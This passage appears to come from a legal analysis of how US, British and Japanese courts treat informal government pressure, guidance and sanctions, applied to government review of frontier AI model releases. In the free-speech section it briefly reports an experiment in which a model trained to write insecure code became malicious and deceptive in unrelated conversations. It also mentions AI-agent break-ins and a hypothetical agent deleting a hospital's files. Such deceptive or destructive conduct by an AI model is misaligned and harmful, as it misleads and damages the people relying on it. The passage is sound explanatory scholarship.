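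In *Bantam Books*, the justices looked at the commission's authority, the wording of its notices and the wholesaler's reaction. Lower courts usually consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Gorsuch called these only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog. The main question is whether a reasonable person could hear a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

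Practical pressure counts for much more under this test than under the rule on final agency action. The Rhode Island commission could not impose penalties itself, and its notices changed nobody's legal rights. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning in the mining case, the publishers probably could not have sued under the APA. But mining companies could not have used the *Bantam Books* test, because officials were trying to reduce pollution rather than restrict speech.

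### Proving that pressure caused the harm

Someone harmed by another company's decision must also show that the government caused that decision. In 2021, White House and public health officials repeatedly pressed Facebook and other platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 that they considered false. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing.

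Justice Barrett pointed out that the platforms had restricted such posts before many of the conversations and had their own reasons for doing so. The users needed to connect the restrictions on their posts to pressure from particular officials. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that it was likely to harm them again. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that one user had shown enough and that the officials had plainly coerced Facebook.

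A customer who lost access to an AI model would face the same difficulties if the developer had held the model back partly to finish its own safety work. OpenAI's public statement that officials had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 is better evidence of the cause than most of what the users in *Murthy* had. The customer would still have to show that officials were likely to make another such request and that OpenAI would agree to it. A developer could more easily prove why it waited, because its executives could testify about their own decision.

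### Conditions on government money

The government can also use its spending to put pressure on speech. In 2003 Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but generally only if they adopted "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution". Some groups feared that such a policy would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. The government could refuse to fund campaigns to legalise prostitution, because it could decide what its money paid for. But it could not make a group adopt an opinion as its own to receive the money, because the group would then have to hold to that opinion in its privately funded work too. Lawyers call such a requirement an unconstitutional condition. Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds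 of condition is not always clear.

The Energy Department's clause on ideological neutrality is probably lawful under that distinction, because it covers the AI system the department is buying. If the department also demanded neutrality in the developer's public version, it would be using its contract to control speech it was not paying for.

The same principle protects what a contractor says about the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a Kansas rubbish haulier who said he had lost his county contract for criticising local officials. Courts must still weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection. Anthropic made a related retaliation argument, which Lin accepted in August 2026 and the D.C. Circuit rejected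 in September.

A contract clause requiring a developer to submit every future model for review would be an unconstitutional condition on speech only if releasing a model is speech. Otherwise, the developer would have to challenge the clause under the nexus test in procurement law.

### The argument that releasing a model is speech

The argument against compulsory review has five steps:

1. Computer code can be speech.
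2. An AI model is code of that kind, or at least a tool that people use to speak and to learn.
3. A developer that must wait for officials before releasing a model therefore needs a licence to speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint.
4. Courts allow such licences only with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and the burden of proof on the government.
5. The frontier review lacks most of these safeguards, so officials may not make it compulsory.

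The idea that code is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated such software as a weapon that needed an export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was a way of sharing ideas and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

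The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, thinks the government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos raise the same problem. It argues that free expression requires access to such tools, but accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

The second step is the weakest. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them with each other. They expect less protection for the weights, which nobody can read as an argument or an idea. They compare weights to object code, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its ruling. This is a serious problem for developers, because customers usually use a running model without seeing the code that trained it.

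A model's answers are a better basis for the free speech argument. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a campaign leaflet is still speaking, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the result as the user's speech. Readers have rights too, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The law on chatbots is unsettled, however. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

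The required safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board. If releasing a model is protected in the same way as showing a film, the review has obvious faults. The NSA's threshold is secret, the order sets no time limit on the trusted partners' exclusive access, and nobody has to justify a longer delay to a judge. But the argument applies only if officials make the review compulsory, because a developer that is really free to release its model without approval does not need a licence to speak.

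### The reply that testing regulates conduct

The government would reply that it is testing what a model does. NSA staff want to know whether a model can break into a computer, and the political views it expresses do not affect the result. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny when officials regulate something for reasons unrelated to its message. Under that test, the government needs an important aim and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

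Courts have accepted this reasoning for software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code could be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the unlocking. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the copyright law behind that order. It accepted that the law might make some things harder to express in code but found that the law did not target that expression.

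Mark and Scher favour this reply but discuss two objections to it. Most of what a language model produces is text, so a safety test is usually a test of what the model writes. Training a model to pass the test can also change its answers on other subjects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to programming. Mark and Scher still distinguish a model that refuses to give instructions for a biological weapon from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

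If a court decided that the tests restricted speech because of its content, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule. The government rarely meets this standard, but it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction, but the break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed in 2026 make the danger much easier to prove.

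The reply is most convincing for agents. An agent that deletes a hospital's files has acted on the hospital, even though its commands were text. The reply is less convincing for a chatbot that explains a well-known software flaw, because a textbook can do the same. It would be weaker still if officials asked a developer to withhold a research paper about its model. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret military history, and some justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

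Even if the government wins the argument about conduct, it may not be able to keep its standards secret. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for rallies in public parks, the Supreme Court held that a permit system that applies regardless of the content of speech needs adequate standards to guide officials and let courts review their decisions, though not all the safeguards required of film censors. A compulsory AI review with a secret threshold might fail that test, although judges could be more lenient if they examined the standards in private.

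### Applying the factors to a request for delay

Suppose officials ask a developer to put off a release by six weeks. The four coercion factors could point in either direction, depending on who asks and how:

| Factor | Probably persuasion | Probably coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | An official asks whether the company would consider waiting | An official sets a deadline for agreeing |
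| Power over the company | A NIST scientist asks | The head of export licensing asks |
| Mention of consequences | None | "You saw what happened to Fable" |
| The company's reaction | It negotiates a shorter delay | It cancels the launch that night |

The public evidence does not show which column fits the request about GPT-5.6, because nobody has published the request's wording and OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it. Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal" came after the release, so it is better evidence for a later case than for this one.

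In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londoño (2026) calls the review "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that the restriction on Fable shows that companies which refuse the tests are likely to face retaliation. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable before its release, so the restriction does not show that officials punish companies for refusing tests. It does show that they have a powerful sanction and will use it at short notice, which matters for the second factor.

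A coercive request would violate the First Amendment only if officials meant to punish or suppress speech. If an official threatened a developer only because its model could attack power stations, the developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model was speech. The developer would have a much stronger case if the official wanted to delay the release so that the model's unflattering answers about the President could be changed.

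Officials could also have both a legitimate worry about a model and a grudge against its maker. Suppose they asked a company that had criticised the administration to delay a model, but made no such request of a rival releasing a similar one. The company could cite the difference in treatment as evidence of retaliation. It would not need to prove that a model is speech, because its criticism certainly was. But it would have to show that the two models were equally dangerous, which could be difficult because the NSA's test results are classified.

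## How British courts treat guidance and informal sanctions

A developer could probably get a court to hear a challenge to non-statutory guidance more easily in Britain than in the United States. British judges have no equivalent of the strict American test for final agency action, and they have reviewed the decisions of a body with no legal powers. But they rarely strike down the guidance itself. A challenger usually does better by attacking the sanction behind it, although no court ever ruled on the largest British programme of such sanctions, the pay policy of the 1970s.

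### Powers that need no statute

British ministers get most of their powers from Acts of Parliament. They also exercise the royal prerogative, a set of historic powers that courts still recognise, such as making treaties, issuing passports and sending troops abroad. Judges can review many uses of these powers. In the GCHQ case (1985), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that Margaret Thatcher would normally have had to consult staff before banning trade unions at an intelligence centre. The unions still lost because the judges accepted her national security reasons for not consulting.

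Government departments rent offices and publish leaflets about flu, though neither statute nor prerogative obviously gives them the power to do so. Some lawyers trace these acts to a "third source" of power, the Crown's ability to do many things that any person may do. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's senior legislative drafter, advised that a minister may exercise any of the Crown's powers unless a statute prevents it. Officials later built on his memorandum, and by 2013 the Treasury was describing a "Ram doctrine" under which ministers can do anything a private person can do, unless legislation limits them.

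The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* rejects that doctrine. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, told the committee that Ram had never claimed anything so broad. The committee concluded that ministers also have to respect human rights, other people's existing rights and the general rules of public law. For example, a minister may not boycott a brand on a whim, as a private shopper can, because public law forbids ministers to act irrationally. Witnesses disagreed about what power remains. Lord Lester thought it covered only supporting tasks such as paying salaries and signing contracts, while the Attorney General thought it went further.

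The courts have not settled how far the government may act without statutory powers. In *ex parte C* (2000), the Court of Appeal let the Health Secretary keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one. Lady Justice Hale reasoned that a private person could have kept the same list. Eight years later, in a case about local government reorganisation, Lord Justice Carnwath followed that ruling because it bound him, but he found comparisons with private people unhelpful. He thought the government may use its non-statutory powers only for the public benefit and for identifiably governmental purposes. His caution seems right, because a government list could end the career of someone who might lose only one job over a nursery's private list.

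Nobody seriously doubts that a minister may publish advice. The disagreement becomes important when ministers use contracts and lists to make people follow it.

### The pay policy of 1977 and 1978

British inflation rose above 25 per cent in 1975, and the Labour government responded with yearly limits on pay rises. The Trades Union Congress, the unions' national body, agreed to the first two. In July 1977 the government announced a third without a formal agreement, asking negotiators to keep national earnings growth to 10 per cent. No statute set this limit, and an employer that paid more committed no offence.

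Government departments kept a blacklist of companies that had paid their workers more than the pay policy allowed, and ministers refused to publish it. A blacklisted company could lose government orders, discretionary grants and export credit guarantees, which protect exporters against foreign customers who do not pay. In early 1978 departments also began adding terms to new contracts that required the contractor to follow the pay policy and make its subcontractors follow it too, as under a modern flow-down clause.

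In July 1978 the government lowered the pay limit to 5 per cent. That autumn Ford offered its British workers a rise within the limit, and they went on strike. After about two months the company settled for roughly 17 per cent. Ford sold many vehicles to the government, but it evidently preferred risking those orders to losing more production. On 28 November ministers announced sanctions against Ford and about 220 other companies.

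The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' group, said it would challenge the sanctions in court, but the House of Commons voted against them first, passing an opposition amendment on 13 December by 285 votes to 283. The Prime Minister, James Callaghan, won a vote of confidence the next day by 300 to 290, but accepted that he could no longer use the sanctions. Lorry drivers won pay rises of up to 20 per cent within weeks.

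The vote did not change the law, and a government with a secure majority would not have lost it. Parliament stopped the sanctions without anyone deciding whether they were lawful. American judges did rule on President Carter's similar programme six months later, in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*.

### Reviewing a body with no legal powers

The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers in the City of London, Britain's financial centre. In the 1980s it had about twelve members and no powers under statute, prerogative or common law. Sir John Donaldson, one of the country's most senior judges, said it worked "without visible means of legal support" (quoted in Administrative Law Matters, *Datafin Redux*).

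The panel had great practical power. It enforced a code of conduct, and the Stock Exchange could respond to a breach by expelling a member or refusing to list a company's shares. The panel could also refer an offender to the government's trade department, which had statutory powers.

In November 1986 two companies, Datafin and Norton Opax, were competing to buy a third, McCorquodale. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had broken the code by acting in concert with others. The panel dismissed the complaint on 24 November, and the next day a High Court judge refused to let Datafin challenge the decision. Datafin went straight to the Court of Appeal, whose ruling is reported as *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987).

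The panel's barrister argued that courts could review a body only if its power came from a public source, such as a statute. The judges also considered what the panel did. They held that it was an integral part of the government's system for regulating the City, that statutory powers and penalties supported it, and that its authority did not rest simply on the consent of the companies it regulated. They could therefore review its decisions, though they found nothing wrong with this one.

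Donaldson also wanted courts to let the panel's decisions take effect during a bid and to correct any errors afterwards, because thousands of investors trade on the assumption that those decisions are valid. A bidder that wins its case might therefore get only a declaration that the panel was wrong. AI developers could face the same problem, since they would not recover the sales lost to a delayed launch if a ruling came months later.

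The judges excluded from judicial review bodies whose only source of power is the consent of the people they control. In December 1992 the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of the Aga Khan's racehorse, because the club's authority over owners came from their agreement to its rules. If AI developers set up a private panel to certify models and it only advised its own members, a court would probably treat it like the Jockey Club. The panel would look much more like the Takeover Panel if ministers helped to create it and departments refused to buy uncertified models.

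### When the guidance itself is unlawful

The guidance in *Gillick* (1985) told doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare it unlawful, but lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords. Lord Fraser set out several conditions a doctor had to meet that the health department's guidance had left out. The guidance was still lawful, because doctors could follow it without breaking the law.

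Lower courts later developed broader tests, with some judges asking whether guidance created an unacceptable risk that officials would act unlawfully. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), as barristers at 11KBW (2021), the chambers that represented the Home Office, reported. Under that ruling, a judge compares the guidance with the law and asks whether the guidance authorises or approves unlawful conduct by the people it is addressed to.

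That case concerned the guidance on telling members of the public about child sex offenders. A convicted man argued that the Home Office had not explained clearly enough when the police must ask for an offender's views before disclosing his record. The guidance told officers to consider whether to ask, and the justices held that this was enough. They feared that a stricter test would make public bodies reluctant to publish guidance, or force them to pay lawyers to make it as detailed as a textbook.

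A second judgment on the same day showed how narrow the test is. Home Office guidance let immigration officers treat an asylum seeker as an adult if he looked significantly over 18 and had no credible evidence to the contrary. In 2014 a young Eritrean told officers he was 16, but they thought he was an adult and detained him for months. Social workers later accepted his stated age. The UK Supreme Court's *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) records that the Court of Appeal had wanted officers to treat only people who looked about 23, or possibly 25, as adults. 39 Essex Chambers' *R(BF(Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the original guidance. The risk of wrongly detaining children does not make the guidance unlawful, though a child detained by mistake can still sue.

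In *R (A)*, the justices described three ways in which guidance can misstate the law and so become unlawful:

- It makes a wrong statement of law that leads people who follow it to breach their duties.
- The public body had a duty to give accurate legal advice and failed to do so.
- The public body chose to give a full account of the law, but the account was misleading.

An earlier version of the sex offender guidance failed in court in 2012 because it set out a nearly complete procedure with no step for considering the offender's views. Courts also consider who will use the guidance, because caseworkers rely on their own department to explain the law, while police forces can take their own legal advice. A court would presumably expect a frontier developer to have lawyers too, so it would rarely object to gaps in guidance for developers.

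More importantly, the test does not measure how much pressure the government puts on a company. A government that asks a developer to delay a model by six weeks is not approving anything unlawful, because companies may choose when to release their products. The same is true of almost any other request for extra caution.

Claimants can also challenge guidance under human rights law. Harry Miller, a former police officer, did so after the police contacted him about his tweets on transgender issues. In December 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, holding that national police guidance on recording "non-crime hate incidents" interfered with free expression more than it needed to. A developer could try a similar argument if officials asked it to change how a model discussed politics, but the argument would be much less likely to succeed against a test for hacking ability.

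### Requirements that Parliament has not seen

Some statutes require ministers to put their rules before Parliament. The Immigration Act 1971 requires this for the Home Secretary's rules on who may enter and stay in the country, and Parliament can reject them. The Home Office moved some requirements into separate documents that it could change without going back to Parliament. In *Alvi* (2012), it refused a man permission to stay because his job, assistant physiotherapist, was not on a list of skilled occupations in one of those documents. The Supreme Court held that any requirement a migrant had to meet to avoid refusal was a rule, and so had to be put before Parliament.

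The UK Supreme Court reached a different result a year later in *R (New London College) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Colleges needed a licence to sponsor students from outside the European Economic Area, and the Home Office set the conditions for getting and keeping one in guidance that it had never put before Parliament. New London College lost its licence for breaching its duties as a sponsor. A second college, in West London, failed to get the higher status that colleges needed from 2012, because the government had refused entry to more than 20 per cent of the students the college had accepted.

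Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, agreed that the licence conditions were mandatory rules. But the Act covered only requirements that a migrant had to meet, and these conditions applied to the colleges, not the students. A ruling that the licensing scheme was unlawful would also not have helped the colleges in practice, because the Home Office could not then have given them licences under it.

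Migrants' groups that had joined the case argued that the government had no power to run the scheme at all. Sumption rejected this too. He found that the power to control immigration includes the smaller administrative powers needed to exercise it, such as checking sponsors, so he did not have to decide how far any third source of power extends. He added that ministers cannot adopt coercive measures without specific statutory authority.

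He did not think the scheme was coercive, because no college had to take part, and he called the requirements "conditions of participation". Yet he had acknowledged earlier in the judgment that a college with many foreign students could need the licence to survive. If such a scheme is not coercive, a developer that complained of losing only some of its customers would find it hard to show coercion.

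Lord Carnwath reached the same result more cautiously. He thought an incidental power had to belong to a specific function in the statute, in this case admitting people to study. Landmark Chambers' *R (New London College) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* notes that the two judgments bear on whether the government can create a regulatory regime without express statutory authority.

A licensing scheme for AI models would be much harder to defend on either judge's reasoning. The Home Office could attach its conditions to an existing statutory system of immigration control, but Britain has no equivalent for frontier models. Ministers could attach AI conditions to other permissions, such as those for data centres, but only if the conditions served the purposes of those permissions.

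Officials may also break the law by hiding the policy they apply. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation. But from April 2006, officials secretly applied a policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held by a majority that the government had unlawfully detained two men under the secret policy. The men received only nominal damages, because officials would have detained them under the published policy too.

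Under *Lumba*, officials only have to publish enough about a policy for people to argue their case. If a minister used a statutory power to restrict developers according to a secret threshold, the developers could rely on *Lumba* to ask for the main criteria, but the government might still have security reasons to keep the tests themselves secret.

### Punishing lawful conduct

British courts have been more willing to strike down the sanctions that officials use to enforce their wishes. In 1975 the government announced that a colour television licence would rise from £12 to £18 on 1 April. Andrew Congreve, like thousands of others, bought a new licence at the old price before his existing one expired. The Home Office demanded the extra £6 and threatened to revoke his licence if he did not pay. It had a statutory power to revoke licences, but in *Congreve v Home Office* (1976) the Court of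 Appeal held that it could not use that power to extract money it had no right to demand.

Local councils lost two similar cases over apartheid in South Africa. Three members of Leicester's rugby club joined an England tour of the country in 1984. The city council wanted the club to condemn the tour and urge the players not to go. The club opposed apartheid and gave the players the arguments against the tour, but it thought they were free to decide. The council banned the club from a public recreation ground for a year. In *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), the House of Lords held that the council could not use its power over the ground to punish a club that had done nothing wrong.

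In *R v Lewisham LBC, ex parte Shell* (1988), a London council had stopped buying Shell's products where it could find reasonable alternatives, and had encouraged other councils to do the same. The court accepted that the council could consider race relations in its own area when it chose suppliers. But the council also wanted to pressure the Shell group to end its lawful business in South Africa, and this second purpose made the boycott unlawful. Parliament went further that year by prohibiting councils from considering a list of non-commercial matters when they awarded contracts.

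These rulings would have helped a company on the 1978 blacklist, because paying a 17 per cent rise was lawful, just as playing rugby in South Africa was. Refusing an export credit guarantee over pay would have been especially risky for the government, because Parliament had created those guarantees to help exporters. The refusal to buy Ford's vehicles is harder to judge. Ministers, unlike councils, can make some contracts without statutory authority, and controlling inflation was part of their job, whereas ending apartheid was not part of Lewisham council's. A court might therefore have upheld the refusal to buy vehicles even if it would have struck down a refusal of guarantees.

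### AI purchasing guidance

British departments already have non-statutory guidance on buying AI. For example, a Cabinet Office note of March 2024 suggests questions they can ask about a bidder's use of AI. Suppose the Cabinet Office went further and told departments to reject any developer that had refused to let the government test its models.

The Procurement Act 2023 would probably prevent this for most contracts. A department can set conditions for bidders only to ensure that they can perform the contract, and the conditions must be proportionate. The criteria for choosing a winner must relate to what the department is buying. A department buying a hospital chatbot could therefore consider the chatbot's test results, but it could not consider the developer's refusal to submit an unrelated model for testing unless the refusal was relevant to the chatbot or the company's ability to supply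 it.

The guidance would then fail the *Gillick* test, because it would tell departments to break the Act. A developer could also cite *Shell* if the guidance's real purpose was to make the developer open all its models to government testers. Guidance that only told departments to ask whether anyone independent had tested the chatbot would be lawful, even if it never mentioned the Act.

Ministers have wider powers where security is at stake. The Act lets them exclude suppliers that threaten national security, and many defence and intelligence purchases follow different rules. But a company's refusal to take part in a voluntary test would be weak evidence of a threat unless officials could identify a particular danger in its products.

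### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models with their developers' permission. Major developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements. The institute needs no special legal power to ask for access, and developers can refuse without breaking the law.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, the institute is not guaranteed to see a model before release or learn about an incident. It also cannot require a developer to act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

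The institute's access came into doubt in September 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute also wrote that month that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked foreign testers, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

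On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. A British court could have done little if the institute had not regained access, because no statute gave the institute a right to it.

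A developer would have little to challenge if the institute only asked to test its models. The institute is plainly part of the government, so the developer could satisfy *Datafin*, but it would struggle to meet the *Gillick* test because giving testers access to a model is lawful. The developer would have a better case if ministers added a threat. If a minister refused planning permission for its data centre because the developer had declined a model test, it could rely on *Congreve* and *Wheeler*, because planning powers exist to control the use of land.

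Publicity would be harder to challenge in court. A minister could tell Parliament which developers had refused access, and a court could not review that statement. Outside Parliament, the minister would have to be accurate and fair, but a company that sells models to banks might still fear being named more than a court case.

The government had not introduced a frontier AI bill when the Commons committee reported on 18 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants one in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a model's deployment. Developers may speak more openly to the institute's testers if those testers cannot punish them. The regulator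 would still have trouble controlling training abroad, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

The government's own plans are more modest. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to help identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement placed no obligation on AI developers. She warned that even the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed.

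## Whether practical effect is enough in Japan, South Korea and the European Union

In the United States, courts applying *Bennett v. Spear* usually do not review guidance unless it has legal consequences, while a British court in *Datafin* reviewed a body with no legal powers. Courts in Japan, South Korea and the European Union have had to decide more directly whether heavy practical effect can take the place of legal effect. Japan's Supreme Court accepted in 2005 that it can, at least when ignoring the guidance would almost certainly ruin the recipient's project. South Korea's Constitutional Court asks whether the guidance has a strong regulatory character, and its judges have disagreed about how to tell. The EU's Court of Justice does not accept practical effects as grounds for annulling guidance, though it will examine the guidance if a national court asks.

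### How Japanese guidance got its force

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines administrative guidance as advice, a recommendation or a similar request that asks a particular person to do or not do something, for a purpose within the agency's responsibilities. The definition excludes "dispositions", official acts that directly create or fix someone's legal rights or duties. An order to close a restaurant is a disposition, while a letter suggesting that it close early is guidance. Kato Seminar's *行政指導* (2021), a text for law students, distinguishes guidance that restricts people from guidance that helps them with information or settles their disputes. It describes restrictive guidance as the hardest to reconcile with the principle that officials act under statute.

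The distinction matters because Japanese courts can normally quash only a disposition. Dziubla, in *The Impotent Sword of Japanese Justice*, treats this requirement as a barrier to suing the administration.

Officials who controlled a permit could withhold it until the applicant cooperated, and they could use quotas in a similar way. For years after the Second World War, importers needed an allocation of foreign currency from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), so the ministry could limit how much of a raw material a company bought abroad.

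Publicity is a less reliable way to secure compliance. In April 2020 the governor of Osaka published the names of six pachinko parlours that had refused to close during the pandemic. A statute let him name them but not fine them. Some of the parlours then drew more customers, because gamblers knew which ones were open.

### The Sumitomo Metal dispute

Scholars have often cited a 1965 dispute as proof of MITI's power. Demand for steel had fallen, and in July the six largest steelmakers agreed to cut production to 90 per cent of an earlier level. They asked MITI to endorse the cut, hoping its endorsement would protect them from antitrust prosecution and hold each of them to the agreement. Sumitomo Metal had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted exports left out of the quotas. In November it announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI's vice-minister,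 Shigeru Sahashi, replied publicly that the ministry would limit the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo had won. It had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the last quarter of 1965. In January 1966, MITI and the industry agreed to ignore the 55,000 tons that it had exported. That August, Sumitomo announced that it would not comply if the limits continued into October, and MITI ended them within days. In the usual account, which Frank Upham's 1987 book on Japanese law made familiar to English readers, Sumitomo gave in and its president visited his rivals to promise cooperation.

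Miwa and Ramseyer also argue that MITI never punished Sumitomo, because it allotted the company all the coal needed for its quota. This argument is less convincing, since Sumitomo needed more coal than that to produce above its quota. But the threat was weak, because Sumitomo had about two months' coal in reserve and wanted to exceed its quota by about 10 per cent, so the reserve could have covered the extra production for twenty months. Sumitomo could also import pig iron without restriction.

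The outcome looks like a compromise that favoured Sumitomo, although it still accepted a cut for the other 33,000 tons. It is poor evidence that MITI could make unwilling companies obey, because the five companies that followed the guidance had asked for it. Miwa and Ramseyer go further and claim that Japanese officials hardly ever had such power, but one dispute is not enough to establish that.

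No court ruled on the coal threat, but the Tokyo District Court considered MITI's trade powers in 1969. A Japanese group wanted to show industrial equipment at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. Some of it was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had informally agreed not to sell to communist countries, and MITI refused an export licence. The court held the refusal unlawful because the statute let MITI consider direct economic effects, but not indirect ones such as American retaliation. Japan later gave the ministry express power to restrict exports for security reasons. The court's reasoning would still help a developer if officials refused it an export licence because it had skipped a voluntary safety test.

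Companies that follow guidance also take a legal risk. During the oil crisis of the early 1970s, Japanese refiners cut production and fixed prices under MITI's supervision. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of their criminal convictions. The trial court had reasoned that MITI's advice did not bind the companies, which had asked the ministry to enforce the cartel.

### Withholding a building permit

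In October 1972 a company applied to build a nine-storey block of flats in Shinagawa, Tokyo. The law gave the building official 21 days to check the plans and almost no discretion to refuse plans that met the rules. In December neighbours complained that the block would take their sunlight and cause strong winds. Tokyo's officials asked the company to settle with the neighbours, and it held more than ten meetings. The building official finished his check on 26 December and found nothing wrong, but he withheld the permit while the talks continued.

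In February 1973 Tokyo announced new height limits that would apply from 19 April. Officials asked the company to redesign the block and said it would get no permit until it settled the dispute. The company feared that the new limits would take effect before the talks ended. On 1 March it filed a formal complaint demanding a decision. It paid the neighbours compensation at the end of March, received its permit on 2 April, and sued for its extra building costs and interest.

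The Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the company in July 1985. It held that officials may withhold a permit for a reasonable time while the applicant voluntarily cooperates with guidance, but that this becomes unlawful once the applicant has sincerely and clearly refused to wait any longer for a decision. The court allowed an exception where it would find, after weighing the applicant's loss against the public interest, that the refusal offended ordinary ideas of justice. The company had negotiated in good faith and had a sound reason to stop, so Tokyo owed damages for the delay after 1 March.

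Yamamoto, in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, a study of when guidance is unlawful, thinks the Court was too lenient with Tokyo. In his view, officials had to issue the permit as soon as the plans met the rules, and guidance could not make further delay lawful. If Tokyo needed more time for such disputes, he says, it should have asked Parliament to change the law. His reading fits the statute better, but it would have removed the neighbours' best chance of a settlement.

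The Court's rule protects only applicants who are willing to object, because officials are not liable for a delay until the applicant objects. An applicant can also go to court while the delay continues. In a case from Yamanashi, west of Tokyo, the builder of a block nearly 20 metres high was asked under local guidance to get the approval of the town and the prefecture before applying for a permit, although no height limit applied there. The builder applied and received no decision. In a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the court declared the official's failure to decide unlawful.

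### Paying for a school in Musashino

Musashino, a suburb of Tokyo, was short of schools in the late 1960s because developers were building so many flats. In 1971 the city adopted guidelines with no basis in statute. They asked anyone building 15 or more flats to provide land for schools or contribute to the cost, at ¥544,000 a flat for most projects. The city warned that it might refuse water and sewerage to builders who did not comply. Tokyo's permit offices helped by sending applicants to the city first.

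Only one construction company held out. The city refused it water in 1975. A court ordered the city to supply it, but the company still agreed in a settlement to pay the equivalent of the school contribution. Two years later the city refused water to another of the company's buildings. Prosecutors charged the mayor under the Water Supply Act, and the courts convicted him. He had spent ¥1.5 million of the city's money on his defence lawyers, according to the Courts of Japan, and residents sued to make him repay it. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the repayment order against him.

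In 1977 a landowner planned a three-storey block of rented flats. The guidelines set his contribution at ¥15,232,000, the rate for 28 flats. He had already agreed to give the city land for a road and lend it land for a park. He twice asked for a reduction or more time, and both times officials told him there was no precedent. His architect warned him that without the city's approval he would get no water. He paid, then sued to get the money back.

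Japan's Supreme Court ruled in February 1993 that a city may ask a builder for a donation if it leaves the builder free to refuse. The court held that Musashino had in effect tried to force the landowner to pay, even though its guidelines had wide public support and a good purpose. The guidelines set out exact sums like a tax, officials allowed no exceptions, and the city had already cut off a builder who disobeyed. The court sent the case back to the lower court, where the city settled by paying the landowner the amount of the contribution.

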